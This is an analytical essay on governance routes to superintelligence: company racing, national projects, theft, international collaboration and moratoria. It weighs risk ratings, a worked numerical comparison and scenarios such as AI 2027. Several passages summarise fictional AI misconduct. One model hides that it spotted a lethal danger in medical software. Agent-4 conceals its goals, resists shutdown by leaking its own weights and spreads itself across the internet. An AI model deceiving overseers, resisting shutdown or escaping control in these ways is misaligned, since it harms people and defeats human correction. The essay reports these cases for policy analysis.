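The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they say follow mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios. They give no probabilities, so "High" could mean 20% in one column and 80% in another. If Low counts as 1, Mid as 2 and High as 3, Light-Touch and the US National Project tie on 10 points, with 8 for Threat of Sabotage and 5 for the halt. Someone choosing between the tied routes would prefer the national project if they mainly fear terrorists with biological weapons, or Light-Touch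 if they mainly fear dictatorship.

The scenarios match the four routes only roughly. The match is worst for collaborative development, because the low ratings in the last row are for a halt, in which nobody builds superintelligence. Barnett and Scher mention a single scientific project like CERN as one thing that might follow a halt, but they leave that question for the future. A joint project that started building at once, like the one MacAskill proposes, would need a separate rating, and "Low" for loss of control would be optimistic.

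Exploitation has no row of its own. Theft comes under Light-Touch, where Barnett and Scher expect America's adversaries to steal advanced systems because companies will not secure them against states in time. They also point out that theft makes loss of control more likely, since each new developer is another party that would have to agree to a pause. They list seizure by insiders separately, as one way the national project could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to prepare response plans for both stolen weights and internal power grabs.

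Exploitation would probably need two rows of its own. An outsider who steals the technology spreads it, which raises the risk of misuse but makes it harder for one party to dominate everyone. An insider who takes control of the best system has roughly the opposite effect.

### How far to trust the ratings

Barnett and Scher expect loss of control by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon. On their view, a route can reduce the risk mainly by allowing more time, which is why companies and a national project both get a risk rating of "High". Others start from lower figures, such as the 15% chance of catastrophe in a race that Roussel and colleagues chose. They had found that median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5%, but that 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Their 15% is a reasonable but unmeasured compromise between forecasts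 that answer different questions.

Efforts to prevent an AI takeover may affect the risk more than the type of institution does. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of a takeover at 7% under the most demanding plan and 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. A careful company could therefore be safer than a careless government. Forethought lists bureaucratic incompetence that leads to an AI takeover among the possible drawbacks of the international project it favours.

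The national project's "Low" rating for misuse partly reflects how Barnett and Scher categorize the risks. Keeping a system away from terrorists doesn't stop the government that owns it from misusing it, but they classify that danger as lock-in, a distinction that might not matter to people living under that government.

The high ratings for war risk look sound. Rendall and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A state that was losing ground might also hand its nuclear launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, and an enemy might be able to manipulate an AI given that role.

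Threats of sabotage would prevent a race only while sabotage stayed cheap and deniable. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert attacks, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would risk nuclear escalation. Protecting laboratories against theft would bring that situation closer, because it would also make them harder to sabotage.

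The risk of war under a halt seems higher than "low", though. If inspectors found a secret data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, the other governments would have to decide whether to attack it or let the work continue. They would face the same choice under mutual threats of sabotage, although a halt would give them more chances to settle the matter first.

No scenario is rated better than "Mid" for lock-in. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects into one would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. But keeping the projects separate might not prevent power from concentrating. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved explosively, the first project to build AGI could end up deciding for everyone. The speed of progress may therefore matter at least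 as much as the route.

The online essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* is more favourable to the halt. It interprets Barnett and Scher's work as showing that the halt depends on fewer conditions than the other strategies and has several ways of succeeding. These are advantages only if the conditions are achievable. For example, a strategy that needs three independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, has a 51% chance of meeting them all, which is better than a strategy that needs one condition with a 30% chance.

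### When alignment is easy, or time is short

The best choice depends on circumstances, which a fixed set of ratings cannot reflect. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares how three strategies fare depending on how hard alignment is and how long it will take until AI can fully replace a remote worker. Less than five years counts as short and more than twenty as long. Barnett and Scher name the paper as one of the two works most similar to their own.

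| Strategy | What it involves | When it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | Several regulated developers stay ahead of careless ones and use AI to build defences | Alignment is easy and time is long; with enough time, at any difficulty |
| Strategic Advantage | One state, or a small alliance, takes charge of its laboratories and gets ahead | Alignment is easy or moderately hard and time is short |
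| Global Moratorium | International limits stop development above a certain level | Alignment is very hard and time is short or medium; also when time is extremely short |

In this scheme, alignment is easy if current training methods are enough to make very advanced systems safe. It is moderately hard if it requires methods that are still experimental, such as tools that detect what a model is computing internally. It is very hard if it requires a fundamentally new approach or is impossible.

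If alignment is very hard, nobody can control the result, so it makes no difference who wins the race. Martin and colleagues call this a "suicide race", and only a moratorium prevents it. If alignment is easy but time is short, the main danger is that malicious people get powerful AI before anyone has built defences, and a single project can keep it from them. If superintelligence is decades away, regulators can learn as they go, so there is less reason to accept the risks of a monopoly or the drawbacks of a ban.

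The word "Cooperative" is misleading because the strategy keeps several developers in competition and makes them follow rules. It is closer to a well-regulated version of today's industry than to a joint project. MacAskill's coalition aims for a decisive lead, so it fits Strategic Advantage better. The conditions that favour Cooperative Development are therefore not reasons to support his plan.

The analysis, published in December 2024, gave 2027 as an example of an extremely short timeline. The AI Futures Project's forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026, and now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If the forecasters are right, there is too little time for Cooperative Development, and the choice is between a race and a moratorium. But Martin and colleagues consider a moratorium the hardest of the three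 to bring about, and governments would need time to agree on one, so a shorter timeline makes a moratorium both more necessary and less likely.

Each recommendation assumes that the reader knows how hard alignment is. In an online discussion of the analysis, one commenter objected that nobody knows this. The commenter argued that misalignment would be so much worse than a delay that even a modest probability of hard alignment favours a moratorium, unless the moratorium might prevent good AI forever. On this view, Cooperative Development would be right only if alignment was easy "with extremely high probability", and a state should race only if it was also confident that it would win and that its victory would be better than its rival's.

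A reply defending the analysis largely accepted the point about uncertainty, but added that a half-successful moratorium could be worse than none. A state that paused might lose its lead to a careless rival, and would then have no advanced AI to defend itself with.

The commenters also disagreed about whether a moratorium could succeed. One thought it would require governments to monitor every personal computer, because better algorithms would soon make dangerous AI possible on ordinary machines. Another compared AI chips to pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that governments restrict because people make methamphetamine from it. Some pseudoephedrine always gets past the restrictions, and it would matter more if some AI chips did too, because the technology could kill most of humanity. But if superintelligence still takes a project costing billions, a few unregulated chips would not be enough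 to build it.

### A worked comparison

An example can include both the uncertainty about alignment and the chance that cooperation fails. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose alignment is hard with probability 0.3, and the risks of catastrophe are as follows:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Joint project that holds together | 0.05 | 0.40 |

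The overall risk of racing is

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31

and the risk of a joint project that holds together is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155

If the joint project collapses, the members start racing from a worse position, with less trust and perhaps without the lead that one of them used to have. Suppose this adds 0.10 to the risk of racing, for a total of 0.41. If the chance of collapse is q, the joint project is safer as long as

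(1 − q) × 0.155 + q × 0.41 < 0.31

which is true for any q below about 0.61. On these numbers, governments should prefer a joint project even if they think it will probably fall apart.

Changing one input at a time moves this limit a long way:

| What changes | Risk of racing | Risk of the joint project while it holds | Joint project is safer if its chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
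| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.155 | 61% |
| Alignment is hard with probability 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 46% |
| Alignment is hard with probability 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 72% |
| The joint project's risk is 0.70 if alignment is hard | 0.31 | 0.245 | 39% |
| A collapse adds 0.30 instead of 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.155 | 34% |
| The joint project carries an extra 0.05 risk that its leaders seize power | 0.31 | 0.205 | 51% |

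The commenter's objection holds up fairly well, because the joint project can tolerate a 46% chance of collapse even if there is only a 10% chance that alignment is hard. The reply also holds up, because this limit falls to 34% if a collapse does three times as much damage.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that a joint project halves the risk whether alignment is easy or hard. If alignment is so hard that a joint project and a race both carry a risk of 0.80, the limit is only 26%. A moratorium would then make more sense than a project of any kind. If it carried a risk of 0.02 while it lasted, it would be safer than racing as long as its chance of collapse was below 74%. It would still have to last until researchers had learned how to align a superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

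### How long would an agreement have to last?

The longer an agreement has to last, the more likely it is to collapse. If it has a 5% chance of failing each year, it can run for 18 years before the cumulative chance of failure passes 61%. At 10% a year it can run for 8 years, and at 20% for 4.

Past nuclear agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The essay is about *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

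In the invented example, ten years is close to the longest delay for which an agreement is still safer than racing. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it collapses within ten years is 40%, and it is clearly safer than racing. At 10% a year, the ten-year chance is 65%, and racing is slightly safer. Astral Codex Ten argues similarly, without these numbers, that the parties should move as fast as they safely can, because an agreement that would accomplish nothing for fifty years will probably collapse before then.

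In *AI 2040*, the collaborators raise a shared limit on AI ability in steps, then pause when AI reaches the level of the most gifted people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. If this research went well, a late collapse of the collaboration would do less damage than an early one, because the racers would know more about how to build a safe system. But they might also have more and faster chips by then, as Martin and colleagues warn, so the race could be much quicker.

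China has better reasons to join in this scenario than under most plans. Its leaders share some of the American worries, and an enforced tie would suit them because China is behind. But China's being behind also makes it harder to win support for the deal in Washington.

### Who would notice, and who could act?

All these comparisons depend on someone being able to tell when a project is becoming dangerous. The routes differ as much in this as in the risks themselves. A company's work has the most outside observers, but few of them can order the company to stop. A president can halt a military project with one order, but may hear about a problem only from people who want to continue. In a joint project, several governments may have the power to stop the work, but it is hard to get enough of them to agree.

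Hidden chips are the most obvious gap in an international agreement. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. At constant efficiency, 1.5% of the world's chips would need 67 years to do what all of them could do in one year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same 1.5% would need about four years. The agreement would therefore have to slow research on algorithms too.

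Exploitation is the hardest route to oversee because there may be no project to inspect until someone uses the stolen system.

| Route | Who can see the work? | Who can stop it? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergence, including ordinary company research | Staff and invited evaluators; customers and academics after release | The company; for a network of agents, whoever runs the marketplace, if anyone does | Unreleased models used for research, and abilities that no single system has |
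| Military | Officials with clearance, a few members of Congress, foreign spies | The head of government, or a board if the law creates one; rivals, by sabotage | Warnings from staff who may not speak in public |
| Exploitation | Often nobody until the system is in use | The developer, while the system is still on its computers; afterwards, whoever can reach the taker's | Thefts that leave the original in place, and secret loyalties |
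| Collaborative | Member governments and their inspectors | Enough members acting together, or any member with a working kill switch | Hidden chips, and better algorithms that make a few of them sufficient |

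## What turns one route into another?

A theft, an accident or a trusted system of inspection could each move the development of superintelligence from one route to another, so the routes are better seen as stages than as separate futures. A company might start the work, a foreign state might steal it, and the company's own government might then take charge and later negotiate with that state. The order matters because each stage limits what people can do in the next. For example, inspectors can count a country's chips more easily before its government has a reason to hide them.

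### One story, several routes

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, describes the best-known sequence of this kind. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to speed up its own research. By January 2027 its newest model, Agent-2, has tripled the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, and outside the company only China's spies and about 50 American officials know everything it can do.

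Up to this point, the story is about ordinary company research. In February, China steals Agent-2's weights for DeepCent, its leading company, which the government has been merging with its competitors since mid-2026. Shortly before the theft, the American president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides to wait, because advisers from the technology industry think nationalisation would ruin it.

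In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, the theft leads the government to become much more involved in OpenBrain. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because their superiors fear they might become whistleblowers.

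By August, officials have a plan to take the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. They also ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. DeepCent has only 10% of the world's compute, so China would welcome an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats don't produce one.

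In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and has goals that its makers did not intend. Evidence of this leaks to the public, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain and the government keep racing, deploy the AI throughout the armed forces, and lose control of an AI that eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build an aligned superintelligence. However, this superintelligence obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials, which gives them power over everyone else.

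### Which steps did the authors argue for?

Some steps in the story have a forecast behind them, and others are there because a story needs details.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI does all the coding in AI research by March 2027 | A trend in the length of tasks AI can finish, which had recently doubled every four months |
| Research then speeds up much further | Estimates of how long people would need for the remaining work and how much AI would help |
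| China can steal the weights | RAND's security levels, which put OpenBrain's defences below what would stop a determined state |
| One company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | An assumption |
| The Pentagon hires OpenBrain under a special type of contract | A choice made for concreteness, in which the authors are "not at all confident" |
| The government takes competitors' data centres | A contingency plan, which the authors think would be a political and legal nightmare if chief executives resisted |
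| The slowdown ends fairly well | A deliberate attempt to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point |

One quantitative argument, the forecast of faster research, starts with an AI that can already write code better than the best engineers. The forecast estimates that people working alone would then need about 42 months to build an AI that surpasses the best researchers at every part of AI research. It also estimates that AI would make this work go 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed-up grows exponentially in between, it averages about 10, and the work takes about 4 months.

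Every number in that calculation is uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than after it, and that the events of 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. They chose 2027 because it was roughly the most likely single year, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The political steps are harder to check. The introduction to *AI 2027* mentions war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. These can suggest what leaders might do, but they don't provide a trend to extrapolate. The full sequence is also unlikely even if each step is plausible, so the individual transitions deserve more weight than the sequence as a whole.

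### What changes when several companies are level?

The assumption about OpenBrain's lead already looked doubtful at the start of 2026, when several American companies were competing for first place. In a later variant, written with the AI Futures Project's team, OpenBrain's two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind.

Close competition makes the companies less careful at first. NeuroMorph hurries out a model that a hospital network uses to update its medicine-dispensing software. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers then discover that the model had identified the danger and did not warn anyone. Congress responds by requiring companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing.

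Later, the competition makes it easier to stop a dangerous model. When a memo about Agent-4's hidden goals leaks, the government has Agent-4 and Elaris' best model test each other. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president still orders Agent-4 shut down, partly because the country has another strong model to fall back on. If the government had merged the companies into one national project, it might not have had that choice.

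Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It later spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it. The United States offers other countries computing power in exchange for inspections and gives its closest allies votes on some major decisions. After an attack on a data centre, governments agree to a treaty that halts AI research. The story passes through company research, theft, military rivalry and a form of collaboration within about a year.

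The variant turns out differently partly because there is more competition, but also because it assumes that the AI resists being shut down, that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government responds more competently. A second model is an advantage even without those assumptions, because a government with two comparable models can give one up and still have the other.

### Five triggers and their early signs

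| Trigger | Route it favours | Early sign | Oversight it opens | Oversight it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible military use | Military | Company staff need security clearances | Arms control talks about something everyone has seen | Public warnings from staff |
| Theft by a rival state | Military | Intelligence officers join a company's security team | Government checks on security | Access for outside evaluators and foreign allies |
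| Serious accident | Collaborative if rivals agree on the cause, otherwise regulated companies | Smaller incidents of the same kind | Compulsory tests and new laws | Candid reporting, if companies fear blame |
| A lead that looks permanent | Military | The state that is behind asks for a treaty or threatens the leader's chip supply | Hardly any, unless the leader still has doubts | Negotiation between equals |
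| Trusted verification | Collaborative | Chip registers and trial inspections | Foreign inspection and limits that can loosen in steps | None directly, though companies lose some secrecy |

**Military use.** Officials in *AI 2027* are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, because thousands of copies could look for weaknesses at once. After they learn of it, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A successful, publicly visible attack would probably have a stronger effect, and it could give rivals something specific to negotiate about. The November essay in Qiushi, the Chinese party journal, warned that AI in military command leaves less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. It added that international law does not fully settle who is responsible for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons.

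In *AI 2027*, China's theft of OpenBrain's model weights leads the US government to start treating the company as a military asset. The theft changes American behaviour more than it changes the balance of power. By August, the Chinese company DeepCent is still only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips. Foreign allies can lose access to the models even without a new secrecy law. OpenBrain has promised to let British testers see its models before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the testers see nothing while OpenBrain uses its best models internally.

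Rivals will cooperate after an accident only if they agree about what went wrong. In the variant, American officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned. Chinese experts, misled by their own AI, suspect that the Americans shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve American ambitions. A joint investigation team with access to the model's records might have prevented that disagreement, but rivals would have to set up such a team before an accident happened.

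In RAND's crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage urged the government to act more aggressively (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to dominate them. The best time for a treaty is therefore while both sides think they might lose, as Bostrom argued about collaboration in general. In *AI 2027*, China tries to negotiate after it has fallen behind, when American officials would rather increase their lead.

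A treaty must restrict AI computing much more if governments sign it before they can verify compliance. The variant's treaty takes effect before inspection technology is mature, so governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They can restore those connections only after auditors have devices that show whether a server is training a model.

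The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* is meant to avoid such an emergency by starting earlier, with a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). AI Futures Project would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would make secret leads less likely, but it would also make dangerous methods available to everyone, including people not bound by any treaty.

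### Planning without knowing which comes first

A government can't know which trigger it will face. RAND's response, in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026), is a strategy called "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now to keep many options open. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, explains, RAND distinguishes seven basic strategies:

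| Strategy | What the United States would do | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and hold other countries back | Military |
| Co-Development | Build superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | Collaborative |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary promises, outside tests and incident reports | Company research with light rules |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt that countries can verify | None, because nobody builds it |
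| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign projects, by force if necessary | None, though it relies on military power |
| Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could survive hostile AI | None, because it assumes prevention has failed |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and competition to make AI safe | Company research |

The best choice depends on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can live together stably, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. For example, a cooperative halt makes sense only if states can restrain themselves. If they can't, the United States could stop other countries only by coercion, which requires the ability to suppress their programmes.

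Some triggers would give governments evidence about these unknowns. A successful trial inspection would suggest that restraint is possible, while a failed cyberattack like the one on DeepCent would suggest that suppression is difficult. Governments could try an inspection fairly safely, but testing suppression on a rival could start a conflict.

RAND recommends spending on AI safety, emergency plans, public understanding of AI, and tools for tracking who is developing what and checking whether they are keeping agreements. It also recommends overhauling the national security agencies. Most of this would be useful on several routes, so there is good reason to start before anyone knows which one the world will take.

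But an agreement with China would work only if the United States gave up some of its options, such as racing ahead in secret. China might also see American preparations as a threat, because tools that locate foreign data centres could help either inspectors or Pentagon planners choosing targets. "Freedom of Action" is therefore more useful for preparing to choose than for reassuring a rival once the United States has chosen.

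Two other RAND publications from 2026 take a similar view. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a security architecture that keeps competing powers stable while people learn to live with advanced AI. These proposals show that planners at RAND take several futures seriously, but they come from one institution, so they are not independent support.

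Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that actual American policy was closest to Acceleration, and compared it to improving a car's engine without buying seatbelts or brakes. Eight days later, companies signed the White House Accord, which promised outside auditors and so moved American policy slightly towards Preparedness.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Private companies still build the leading systems, and governments are moving closer to those companies. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the knowledge of their weaknesses. Governments therefore need the companies as partners even where they have the legal power to command them.

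The American government has become more involved with AI companies mainly through voluntary promises and a task force that started with no legal authority over them. The United States is therefore still far from the situation in *AI 2027* after the theft, when officials could decide who worked on a company's models.

China also relies on companies, although the state has more influence over them. The full merger that *AI 2027* describes does not seem to be under way. Anthropic's reports that Chinese developers copied its models in separate campaigns are indirect evidence against a merger, since separate campaigns would be wasteful if the companies already shared their data and computers. But companies could share some work and still compete over the rest. The House Homeland Security Committee has alleged state backing and links between Zhipu and the Chinese army, which could exist with or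 without a merger.

Chinese officials seem to be taking loss of control more seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. Qiushi published its warning about loss of control on 16 November and its website published a shorter version on 27 November, so the wording was probably deliberate.

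The same essay shows why a shared fear may not lead to cooperation. It blames unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. According to Qiushi, these policies have reduced trust between the great powers and made it hard to work together on military AI or joint risk assessments. Beijing would probably see MacAskill's coalition of American allies as another such club, even with an invitation to join later. China supports a different forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began in Shanghai in 2026. However, an essay in a party journal is much weaker evidence of policy than a law or an offer to admit inspectors.

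### How likely is a government takeover?

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up. In *AI 2027*, officials move closer to the company in steps and keep its managers in place, at least until the crisis over Agent-4. Segal argues that if the government politicised its relationship with the laboratories or overstepped its role, innovation would slow and other countries would trust American technology less. A frightened government might ignore this argument about what it should do.

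Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a takeover. A president could leave a company's shares with its investors but control who works there, which models it may release and what its staff may publish. According to the scenario, seizing data centres is likely to cause legal trouble, but a company that wants government protection against spies might accept most of these conditions voluntarily. In the United States, control through security contracts looks considerably more likely over the next few years than outright nationalisation.

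A major theft or attack could change that within weeks. Without one, the clearest early sign would be a contract that lets officials veto a company's hiring or releases. Outsiders might miss it, as in *AI 2027*, where the Pentagon's first contract with OpenBrain is public but gets little attention. Independent evaluators such as METR could help by reporting when a government limits their access, if their agreements with the companies allow it.
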